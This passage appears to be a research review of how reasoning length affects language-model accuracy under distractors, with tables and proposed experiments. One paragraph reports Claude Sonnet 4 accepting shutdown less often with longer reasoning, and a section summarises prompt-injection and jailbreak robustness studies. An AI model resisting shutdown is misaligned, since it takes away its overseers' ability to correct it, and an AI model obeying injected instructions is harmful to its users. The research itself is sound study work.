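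Gema and colleagues write in the abstract that all models have difficulty staying focused on complex deductive tasks, and in the introduction that longer reasoning lowered every model's performance on these tasks. The second claim is too broad, because four of the nine models improved in the controlled setup. The paper also describes DeepSeek-R1's results in that setup inconsistently, as a pronounced decline in the main text and as a trend between flat and noisy in the appendix.

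The average also hides the shape of some curves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the puzzles rose with moderate budgets, fell, and then recovered at larger ones. A test at only two lengths could have shown a gain or a loss, depending on which two.

The 8×8 puzzles have no distracting clues, but they are also larger than the other puzzles. In the controlled setup, o3 improved on them as its reasoning budget grew and showed no clear trend on the smaller grids. Gema and colleagues estimate that an 8×8 grid takes at least 64 deductions and about 6,400 tokens, against 25 deductions and 2,500 tokens for a 5×5 grid. The larger budget may therefore have helped because the 8×8 puzzles need more reasoning. Testing the smaller grids without their distracting clues would settle whether size or the lack of distractors explains the difference.

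### Benchmarks where accuracy did not fall

Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K or GSM-IC, four established sets of arithmetic problems. The GSM-IC problems contain an irrelevant sentence, so the result there shows that irrelevant text does not always make longer reasoning harmful.

The fruit questions may have given a different result for several reasons. A GSM-IC problem takes some calculation, so a model can put its tokens to use, whereas a fruit question leaves almost nothing to work out. A fruit question can also contain up to five distractors, written as riddles or code that seem to require calculation. GSM-IC has also been public since 2023, so models may have met similar problems in training.

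Gema and colleagues take the absence of a decline as a sign that existing benchmarks miss this kind of failure. They built their own tasks to find conditions that trigger it, so their results show that longer reasoning can make distraction worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They acknowledge that most of the tasks are synthetic, and think the tests may therefore underestimate how such failures appear in more complex real settings. The tests could equally overestimate the problem, since people rarely add a riddle about the variety of a fruit when asking how many fruits they have.

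Longer reasoning had little effect on older tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, or on most of the 15 sets of questions used to probe attitudes relevant to AI safety. One exception was a set about whether the model would accept a shutdown. As the models reasoned longer, the share of answers accepting a shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. These questions contain no distractors, but here too the direction of the change depends on the model.

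### Documents and images

*Lost in the Noise* reports that accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens (inverse scaling) when the prompt contained longer distractors, including documents and old conversations. The effect is therefore less likely to be limited to short riddles. But hard negatives in this benchmark also lengthen the traces, so the distractor may have caused both the long traces and the wrong answers.

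Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) separate these possibilities better in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* by comparing distractors in the picture with distractors in the text. They tested four models that reason about images, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B-RL. They could not control the length of the traces through the prompt, so they let the models reason at their natural length and collected five answers to each question.

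Their benchmark, Idis, has two parts. In one, the model names the main object in a photograph to which the researchers have added one to four other objects. In the other, it solves a mathematics problem whose diagram is surrounded by unrelated figures or handwritten formulas. For some of the mathematics problems, the researchers instead left the diagram unchanged and added irrelevant sentences to the question.

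Irrelevant objects and figures in the picture lowered accuracy at every trace length without making the traces much longer. Written words and formulas inside the picture had much the same effect. Irrelevant sentences in the question, however, lengthened the traces and made accuracy fall more steeply with length, as in Gema and colleagues' experiments. Whether the model received the distractor as an image or as text therefore mattered more than the distractor's content.

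The total loss from a distractor can be split into the gap between the curves and the effect of moving along the lower one. If *L*₀ is the model's usual length on clean questions and *L*₁ its usual length with distractors, then

$$A_{\text{clean}}(L_0) - A_{\text{distractor}}(L_1) = D(L_0) + \left[A_{\text{distractor}}(L_0) - A_{\text{distractor}}(L_1)\right].$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on clean questions with 1,000 tokens. With distractors, it scores 80% at that length, but it usually writes 1,600 tokens and scores 74%. Of the 16 points lost, 10 come from the gap between the curves at 1,000 tokens and 6 are associated with the extra length. Capping traces at 1,000 tokens would recover at most those 6 points, and only if the extra length causes the loss. For distractors in an image, where *L*₁ is close to *L*₀, such a cap would recover almost nothing.

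The harm also depended on how the added object related to the main one. A bird cage did little or no damage beside a bird, but a lot in a picture of a vehicle. In the mathematics problems, where all the additions were useless, an unrelated table of data lowered accuracy more than an extra geometric figure. Bae and colleagues suggest that the table was confusing because it looked so unlike the rest of the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, by contrast, distractors did more harm the more they resembled the question.

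All four models are small, and a larger one might respond differently.

### Where longer reasoning made models more robust

The main evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini prompts containing hostile text meant to make the model answer wrongly or break a rule. They measured how often the attacks succeeded as the models spent more compute on reasoning. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

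On arithmetic and competition mathematics, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. The same happened in most cases when the hostile text was on a web page the model had to use to answer a question. In these tests, longer reasoning helped the models ignore text that should not affect the answer.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much compute it was using. The table shows the average number of attempts they needed to succeed at each compute level. It also shows how often attacks that worked at one level succeeded at the others, with 80 trials for each.

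| Requested compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The model was easiest to mislead at the lowest level and took the most attempts to mislead at the highest. Extra compute did not change the number of attempts between levels 2 and 4. The success rate of attacks from other levels stopped improving after level 3, where the gap of one or two points is well within the sampling error for 80 trials.

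Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions. Extra compute gave little or no protection on requests where the rules were unclear and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke them. On some mathematics tests, the attack succeeded more often as compute rose from a very low level, then less often as compute rose further. The researchers believe that a model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the instructions in the hostile text.

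Images are a third exception. More compute generally improved a version of o1 that can process pictures, but the model still made many errors. On pictures altered to fool such models, its failure rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of compute (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Get Rich or Die Scaling*).

Many of the OpenAI charts group responses by the compute the model actually spent. This creates the same problem as the natural setup, but in the opposite direction. A model that gives in to the hostile text at once may also write a short trace, so short traces would look more vulnerable even if length gave no protection. The experiment with human testers avoids this problem because it compares requested levels of compute. OpenAI calls the findings "initial evidence".

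*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to twelve open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used budget forcing, the method from *s1*, to vary the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

One of their tests is close to a distractor test. Each prompt contains a main instruction and some data, and the data includes an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In another test, the model's success rate at keeping a secret contained in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. More reasoning again didn't help with harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

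Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to follow any instructions in the data. A longer trace gives the model more chances to return to that sentence and apply it. Part of the rise may also come from the low starting point, because a cut after 100 tokens can end the reasoning before the model has worked out its task. Recovering from such a cut is different from benefiting from very long reasoning, so the scores at intermediate budgets matter. If the rise ended at 1,000 tokens, it would be no reason to use 16,000.

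### When extra compute helps

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) to explain the uneven results. Under this hypothesis, extra compute helps a model resist an attack more when the parts of the attacked input resemble its training data. A model that cannot interpret an input properly cannot apply its instructions to it, however long it reasons.

The researchers tested the idea on three related vision models with different amounts of training on altered pictures. On four standard benchmarks with altered pictures, the models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5. The researchers then added an instruction to disregard misleading text in the picture and measured how unlikely each model was to produce the attacker's sentence, where higher values mean more resistance. The instruction raised this value from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model but barely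 changed it for the middle one (7.0 and 7.2). The least robust model produced the attacker's sentence despite the instruction.

An experiment by McDonald and colleagues with a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, supports the same conclusion. The model gained little from longer reasoning on altered pictures, but it gained much more after they retrained the component that processes images. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in a trace of 2,048 tokens. The original model mentioned it four times, described it as absent, and answered wrongly.

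Some of this evidence comes from adding compute in ways other than lengthening the reasoning trace. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the protective instruction in the prompt. The hypothesis also concerns hostile inputs, mostly pictures, and doesn't transfer easily to irrelevant text. The riddle about the apple and the orange is in plain English and should contain nothing unfamiliar to Claude Opus 4, yet the model became less accurate with longer reasoning.

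The hypothesis could still apply if what matters is the model's familiarity with leaving information out. Many schoolbook problems require every number they mention, so training on them would give a model little practice at ignoring one. If so, training on questions with irrelevant text should change the slope of the accuracy curve as well as raise it. McDonald and colleagues did not test this, but an experimenter could by measuring the curve before and after such training.

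### Why the results disagree

The studies ask for different things and measure success differently.

| Study | Text to ignore | Does the prompt tell the model to ignore it? | How length varies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Riddles, code | No | Requested budget, or rank | Right answer |
| Bae and colleagues | Objects, sentences | No | Rank | Right answer |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Hostile text | Yes, in the mathematics tests | Requested effort, compute spent | The attack fails |
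| Wu and colleagues | An unrelated instruction | Yes | Software stops or prolongs the trace | The model ignores the instruction |

The most important difference between the tasks is probably whether the prompt includes an explicit rule about what to ignore. In Zaremba and colleagues' mathematics tests, the prompt marks off a stretch of text and includes an instruction to disregard it. More reasoning gives the model more chances to notice and apply that rule. The fruit question has no such rule, so the model has to judge whether the riddle matters, and it has more chances to reverse that decision in a longer trace. This would also explain why extra compute did not help when content rules were unclear.

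The tests also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the counting questions correctly without reasoning, so its accuracy could hardly rise. QwQ-32B ignored the unrelated instruction only 35% of the time at the smallest budget, so it had plenty of room to improve. o3 stayed near 100% on the mathematics questions, so a high starting score doesn't always lead to a decline. But a test can't detect a benefit from longer reasoning if scores start at 100%, and it can easily miss a harm if they start near zero.

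Differences between models may explain much of the remaining disagreement between the studies. The two studies that found greater robustness tested no Claude models, whose accuracy fell most consistently in Gema and colleagues' controlled setup. Where the model families overlap, the controlled results mostly agree. OpenAI's models were stable or improved on the counting questions, and o1 did the same against hostile text. QwQ-32B did better with some reasoning than with none on the misleading mathematics, and better with longer reasoning in Wu and colleagues' tests. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so later models need to be tested separately.

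The same response can also succeed on one measure and fail on the other. Wu and colleagues count a response as a success if the model ignores the embedded instruction, even if it then makes a mistake in the main task. If a model spends 3,000 tokens on the riddle and still answers 2, Gema and colleagues count that as a success, although the riddle clearly affected its reasoning. Recording both outcomes for every response would make the two kinds of study comparable.

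One experiment could separate several of these explanations by giving each model the counting questions with and without distractors, and with and without an instruction to ignore anything irrelevant to the count. With 500 questions, five reasoning lengths (including no reasoning) and three runs, the four versions require 30,000 answers per model. If the instruction stops Claude's decline, its absence explains much of the disagreement. If Claude still declines while QwQ-32B does not, the cause is more likely to be how the models were trained.

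## Testing whether length itself causes the errors

Wrong answers often come with long reasoning traces, for at least three possible reasons. Long reasoning may cause errors. Hard questions may cause both the long traces and the errors. Or a model may make a mistake early and keep writing because its result doesn't work out, in which case the error causes the length. Shortening traces makes a model more accurate only if long reasoning causes errors.

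An early mistake can make longer reasoning look harmful even when the extra tokens help. Suppose a model answers the same question many times. In 70% of attempts, it finds a good approach at once, writes 1,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. In the other 30%, it makes an early mistake, writes 4,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time. The long traces are less accurate, but if stopping them at 1,000 tokens left only 5% of them right, overall accuracy would fall from 78.5% to 68%.

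### What each design can establish

| Design | Could hard questions explain the result? | Could early mistakes explain it? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare traces across questions | Yes | Yes | Almost anything could cause the pattern |
| Rank several answers to one question | No | Yes | Other differences between attempts |
| Impose different budgets | No | No | The method of lengthening may have its own effect |
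| Edit a trace and let the model continue | No | No | An edit usually changes both content and length |

In a budget test, the experimenter should group answers by the budget requested, because grouping them by actual length brings back the problem of early mistakes. Even a well-run budget test measures the effect of only one way of lengthening a trace. Adding "Wait", for example, makes the trace longer but also suggests that the reasoning so far is wrong.

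### Accuracy by length across questions

Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 answers to MATH-500 problems by length and divided them into ten groups of 45. The table gives the accuracy of six of these groups.

| Model | Group 1 (shortest) | Group 3 | Group 5 | Group 7 | Group 9 | Group 10 (longest) | Average words, group 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
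| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 88.9% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long trace is a sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version, but hardly in Qwen3, which routinely writes long traces. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, because Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth. It recovered only in the last group, and with 45 answers per group, that recovery could be due to chance.

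The output limit, which Zhai and colleagues give as 8,192 tokens per trace, may also explain part of the contrast. Qwen3's longest responses average 8,898 words, and a word normally takes at least one token, so the limit cannot have applied to them as described. DeepSeek-R1's longest responses average 4,525 words of mathematical text, which could be close to 8,192 tokens. If the limit cut off many of DeepSeek-R1's traces but few of Qwen3's, it would have made length look more harmful for DeepSeek-R1.

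These groups also mix easy and hard problems. To partly correct for this, Zhai and colleagues discarded every DeepSeek-R1 answer longer than the median for its difficulty level. Accuracy was 87.6% among the remaining answers, compared with 79.8% among all answers. Longer answers were therefore more likely to be wrong even within a level, although problems at the same level still differ in difficulty.

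Training a model to write less tests the effect of length more directly. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to have longer traces than its right ones. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for tokens after the first correct answer in a trace. Across seven benchmarks, the average response shrank from 8,298 tokens to 5,918, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. For Qwen3-32B, responses became 40% shorter and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%.

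If length alone caused many of the errors, training with a length penalty should have raised accuracy. This evidence is indirect because training changes more than length. The penalty also applied only to correct answers, so it did not directly target long wrong ones.

### Several answers to the same question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) controlled for differences between questions by comparing answers to the same question. The study tested ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics questions from the HARP collection and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 16 times.

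For answer *i* to question *q*, let *L* be the length of the trace and *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's averages and correlated what remained:

$$r = \text{corr}\left(L_{qi} - \bar{L}_q,\; c_{qi} - \bar{c}_q\right).$$

If a question's traces average 3,000 characters and one of them has 5,000, that trace counts as +2,000, whether the question is easy or hard. The analysis excludes questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since length cannot predict a result that never varies.

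For most models, shorter traces were more often right on both sets of questions. The relationship was clearest on the harder mathematics questions. Results were mixed on the easier ones, where some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

These correlations rule out question difficulty as the explanation, but not early mistakes. Temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, may also be a problem, though a smaller one. For every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 16 answers came from four temperature settings. If a higher temperature made traces both longer and less accurate, it would produce a negative correlation by itself. Comparing only answers drawn at the same temperature would rule this out.

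In He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *To Think or Not to Think*, the effect of length depended on how often the model could solve the question. The researchers drew 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K and MATH-500. They called a question hard if the model got at most 25% of its answers right, partially solvable if it got more than 25% and up to 75% right, and easy above that. They expressed each length as

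$$z = \frac{L - \text{mean length of right answers}}{\text{standard deviation of right answers' lengths}}.$$

Accuracy on partially solvable questions was highest when *z* was near or slightly below 0, and it fell for both much shorter and much longer traces. Accuracy on hard questions stayed low at every length, while accuracy on easy ones stayed high, with a slight drop among the longest traces. The pattern was broadly similar for two Gemma 4 models and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though less clear in some cases.

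The flat curve for easy questions is partly unavoidable. Depending on the model and dataset, the model answered between 72% and 94% of the easy questions correctly all 64 times, so length could not affect accuracy on them. Feng and colleagues' stronger results on harder questions fit this pattern, because their difficulty levels came from people, and a question that people find hard may be one that a good model solves about half the time.

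The peak near 0 also depends on how He and colleagues scaled the lengths. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its right and wrong answers have the same average length, but the lengths of the wrong ones have twice the standard deviation. If both sets of lengths are normally distributed, accuracy peaks at 67% at *z* = 0 and falls to 31% at *z* = 2 or −2. A peak therefore does not show that a model would do better if every trace had the average length of its right answers.

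He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward that subtracted a penalty for length. Its traces became shorter at every difficulty level. Accuracy rose on a notable share of the partially solvable questions but barely changed on the hardest and easiest ones. This fits the idea that extra length does some harm on partially solvable questions. But the reward also included a point for each right answer, which could raise accuracy by itself. The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained for correctness alone.

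### Removing failed branches

Feng and colleagues then looked for something in long traces that might explain the errors. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of steps in abandoned attempts}}{\text{number of all steps}}.$$

A 16-step trace with 4 steps in an approach that the model abandoned has an FSF of 0.25. A lower FSF was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions, more consistently than shorter length was.

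When Feng and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the lowest FSF, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 was about 5% to 13% higher than when they chose at random. Choosing the shortest trace also helped most models. They count this experiment as causal evidence, but picking one trace from a set does not change any trace. The experiment shows that FSF helps predict which answers are right, which could be true whether a high FSF causes failure or is only a symptom of it.

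Their editing experiment is stronger evidence. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and located the first and last failed branch in each. A failed branch is a stretch of reasoning that the model later abandoned. They cut each trace at the end of the branch and made three versions of what was left: one with the branch, one without it, and one with a short summary in its place. The model continued each version eight times, with no token limit. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

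| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The model had already abandoned the attempt, or was about to, but its text still affected what the model wrote next.

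Removing a branch takes out its ideas and also shortens the text the model continues from. The summaries help separate these effects because they describe what failed in far fewer words. For GPT-OSS-120B's first branches, the summary helped very little, so the ideas in the branch seem to have done harm even without its length. In the other three cases, the summary worked nearly as well as removing the branch. The harm there came from the full text, but the experiment doesn't show whether its length or its detail was responsible. Replacing the branch with sound reasoning of the same length would separate the two.

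The choice of traces also limits the result. All of them ended in a wrong answer, so most probably contained a mistake. Cutting almost any stretch might remove the mistake and improve the model's chances of answering correctly. Feng and colleagues could check this by removing stretches of the same length that were not part of a failed branch, and by making the same edits to traces that ended correctly.

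### More varied answers without better reasoning

*Does Thinking More always Help?* extended R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning by repeatedly adding "Wait". The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% with its usual 385 reasoning tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. The paper suggests that the early gain came from more varied answers, not from better reasoning.

They explain this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward for an answer is a bell curve of width $\sigma_r$, centred on the best answer, and *d* is the distance between that centre and the model's average answer. The expected reward is

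$$E[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2)}} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2)}\right).$$

This formula uses a bell curve with an area of 1, so even a perfect answer earns only about 0.40 when the width is 1. Multiplying by $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\pi}$ gives a perfect answer a reward of 1, which makes the numbers easier to read. With a width of 1 and a distance of 2, the results are:

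| Variance of the model's answers | Expected reward, peak scaled to 1 | Expected reward, original formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.121 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.088 |

With no variance, every answer is 2 away from the best one. With a variance of 3, some answers land near the peak. With a variance of 15, many land too far to either side. The average answer is 2 away from the best one in all three cases, so the reward rises and then falls even though the model gets no better at finding the answer.

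The reward is highest when $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2 = d^2$, which here means a variance of 3. If *d* is no larger than $\sigma_r$, any extra variation lowers the reward.

The researchers tested this idea by drawing several answers after each "Wait" and calculating their entropy, which measures how much the answers vary and is 0 when they are all the same. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5%, then reached 3.0 as accuracy dropped below its starting level.

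The rise in entropy shows that the answers became more varied, but not that the variety caused the change in accuracy. Entropy would also rise if long reasoning introduced mistakes that turned right answers into various wrong ones.

It is also hard to explain a gain from such a high starting accuracy with this model. Suppose that the average answer is exactly right on 82% of questions and 2 away from the reward's peak on the other 18%. With no variance, the expected reward is 0.84. With a variance of 3 on every question, it falls to 0.46, because the loss on the first group is much larger than the gain on the second. More variance could raise accuracy only if the increase came mainly on questions the reasoning model was getting wrong.

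A simple check is to record each question's most common answer at each reasoning length. If longer reasoning only makes answers more varied, the most common answer should usually stay the same. If it improves the reasoning, more of those answers should change from wrong to right.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a more formal version of this distinction, the bias–variance decomposition. Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. For a multiple-choice question, let *y* be a list with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, *f* the same kind of list for the option the model chose, and $\bar{f}$ the average of *f* over many attempts. In the squared-error version,

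$$\underbrace{E\,\lVert f - y \rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar{f} - y \rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\,\lVert f - \bar{f} \rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly in 4 of 10 attempts. One picks the same wrong option in the other six, which gives a squared bias of 0.72, a variance of 0.48 and an error-incoherence of 0.4. The other picks each of the three wrong options twice, which swaps the bias and variance values and gives an error-incoherence of 0.6. The models are equally accurate, but the second makes less consistent errors. The paper's main results use a version based on probabilities, and this squared-error version gave similar results.

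The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on GPQA, with at least 30 answers per question. For each question, they split the answers at the median trace length. Errors were substantially more inconsistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. They found a similar pattern when they split attempts by number of actions on SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software.

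Similar accuracy in the two halves does not necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, who also used GPQA. The models differ, and with a few thousand traces even a correlation of about 0.05 is statistically significant, although it would make little difference to accuracy.

When Hägele and colleagues instead asked for larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy improved, and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that length alone does not make errors inconsistent. A more likely cause is something that tends to occur in naturally long traces, such as an early mistake. The companies do not disclose how their budget settings work, so a larger budget may also change the reasoning in ways other than length.

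By contrast, the small models in *Does Thinking More always Help?* gave far more varied answers as their traces grew. That paper overrode the model's attempts to stop and stretched some traces to about 40 times their usual length, which is a much bigger change than a higher effort setting. The measures also differ. Entropy reflects all the variety in the answers, whereas error-incoherence is a share of the error and can rise even when the answers become less varied.

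### Which distractor results hold up

None of these six studies compared the same questions with and without distractors, but their designs show how much to trust the results of studies that used them.

| Result with distractors | Could hard questions explain it? | Could early mistakes explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models became less accurate on counting questions at larger requested budgets | No | No |
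| Four models predicted grades less accurately at larger requested budgets | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% in its longer natural traces | No | Yes |
| All nine models did worse on zebra puzzles in their longer natural traces | No | Yes |
| Added sentences made accuracy fall more steeply with length in models that reason about images | No | Yes |

The results for the Claude models on counting questions are the strongest evidence that longer reasoning can make distraction worse, because the experimenters chose the budgets and used the same questions at each one. The grade predictions also pass both checks, but they were not tested without the irrelevant facts, so the errors may reflect a general problem with long reasoning rather than distraction.

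DeepSeek-R1's drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that length itself causes errors, because larger requested budgets did not reproduce it. This suggests that early mistakes led to many of its long traces. The zebra puzzle results are weaker evidence for the same reason, and four of the nine models even improved with larger budgets. Accuracy on GPQA also rose with larger budgets in Hägele and colleagues' tests.

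He and colleagues' findings may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy on the misleading mathematics questions only when there were several distractors. With one distractor, the questions may have been too easy for length to matter. Experimenters comparing models should choose the number of distractors for each model so that all the models start with similar accuracy, preferably between 25% and 75%.

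Even the Claude results do not show whether the harm comes from the length of the trace or from what the model writes about the distractor. Feng and colleagues' editing method could test this. An experimenter would take traces that discuss the riddle about the 61%, cut them just after that discussion, and have the model continue from three versions:

- The trace with the discussion of the riddle.
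- The trace without it.
- The trace with an equally long, correct check of the count in its place.

The content causes the harm if the model does badly only when the discussion of the riddle remains, while length causes it if the model does just as badly after the long check of the count. The traces should be a random sample of those that discuss the riddle, including ones that reached the correct answer. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy takes about 300 traces per version.

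The experiment needs a model whose trace can be edited and whose accuracy falls at larger requested budgets. Claude's accuracy falls, but its weights are not public, and users have limited control over its reasoning. Qwen3-32B comes closest among the open-weight models Gema and colleagues tested, because its accuracy may have fallen on the counting questions that included Python code. An experimenter would first have to confirm that decline with more questions.

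## Finding how a distractor changes the reasoning

A drop in accuracy shows that a distractor does harm, but not how. An experimenter can compare a model's traces for the same question with and without the distractor, including traces that end in the right answer. The experimenter can mark where the first candidate answer appears, where the model first mentions the distractor, where it first uses the distractor in a calculation or argument, and where its answer changes. If the answer changes just after the model uses the distractor, the distractor is a plausible cause. Confirming this requires a further test, such as removing the passage that uses the distractor and letting the model continue.

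### How often the distractor appears

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models mention a distractor. They used an image generator to add something true but irrelevant to the pictures in questions about charts, diagrams and other images. After people checked that the right answers stayed the same, 506 questions remained. The distraction reference rate measures how often a model's output mentions the added item, and the harmful reference rate measures how often such a mention comes with a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues report that models frequently mention the distractor in wrong answers and often treat it as evidence.

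A model can mention the distractor in a wrong answer even if the distractor didn't cause the error. Suppose a model mentions the distractor on 200 questions and gets 80 of them wrong. If it gets only 30 of the same 200 wrong without the distractor, the distractor probably accounts for about 50 of the errors. If it gets 70 wrong without the distractor, most of the errors have another cause.

Reasoning models were more sensitive to these distractors than the models they came from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 percentage points when Sun and colleagues added distractors, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The test had 506 questions, so the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. On blurred or noisy pictures, the reasoning models held up about as well as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the extra loss from distractors probably doesn't come from difficulty making out the picture.

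### Returning to the distractor after finding the answer

One trace from Gema and colleagues shows how a model can find the right answer and then abandon it. The prompt tells Claude Opus 4 that it has a board game and a video game and asks for the total number of games. It also contains four distractors:

- There is a 13% probability that the games are imported.
- A friend thinks it highly unlikely that there are more than 38 games in total.
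- There is a 61% probability about who gave the games as presents.
- The friend thinks the number of games is very likely divisible by 2.

Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4 answered 2 and used the friend's remarks only as a check, since 2 is below 38 and even. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it went through these steps:

1. It noted that there were at least 2 games and that the problem was probably simpler than it was making it.
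2. It took the precise percentages as a sign of a deeper relationship and looked for an even number up to 38.
3. It multiplied 13 by 2 and got 26.
4. It went back to the simple reading, with 2 games.
5. It took the word "Calculate" as a hint that counting was not enough, and answered 26.

Gema and colleagues found that models often try to use every fact in the prompt. This can help when every fact matters, and longer reasoning gives a model more room to do it. In this case, however, the model didn't manage to use every fact, because its calculation leaves out the 61%. It accepted a number that fit the friend's two remarks, although 2 also fit them.

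The friend's remarks are partly relevant because they concern the total the question asks for. People rarely say that someone is unlikely to own more than 38 games if they know the person owns two, so the remark suggests a larger total. An experimenter could test whether this implication misled the model by changing the remark to be about the number of books. If the model then answered 2, the original wording would be part of the reason for the error.

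The published trace should also be treated as evidence with some caution, because parts of it read like a running summary ("I'm now exploring percentage interpretations") and may not be the exact text the model wrote.

A reasoning trace can wander even without a distractor. Gema and colleagues compare two traces for a zebra puzzle about eight people; their puzzles of that size contain no distracting clues. The 6,205-token trace reached the right answer, but the 21,774-token trace did not. In its final response after the longer trace, the model considered the right arrangement, which needed a sport for person 6 and a hobby for person 7. It rejected this arrangement because person 6 already had a hobby and person 7 already had a sport, which mixed up the two categories. Running the clean version of a question helps identify such errors.

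### Recognising the wrong problem

A model can also go wrong at the start if a question looks like a famous one. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 simple questions in the style of well-known paradoxes. One is based on the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The model is told that there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are (the answer is 1).

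The models typically began their reasoning on these questions by naming the paradox. They then applied the complicated method associated with it, although the questions didn't require it. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on these questions as they reasoned longer, whether the experimenters set the budget or let the models determine the length.

Ninety-two of the questions had no added distractors, and the rest had one, three, five or seven mathematical puzzles added. When the experimenters set the budget, adding puzzles tended to raise accuracy, especially for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the puzzles made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models focused more on the actual question. For o3, this explanation is based only on accuracy, not on reasoning traces.

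Adding puzzles changes how familiar the question looks, but it also makes the prompt longer and moves the paradox further from the final question. A cleaner test would keep the length the same and change the wording. For example, the prompt could give a 50.7% chance that two people own the same kind of umbrella. If accuracy rose, the model's errors on the original prompt probably came from recognizing the birthday paradox.

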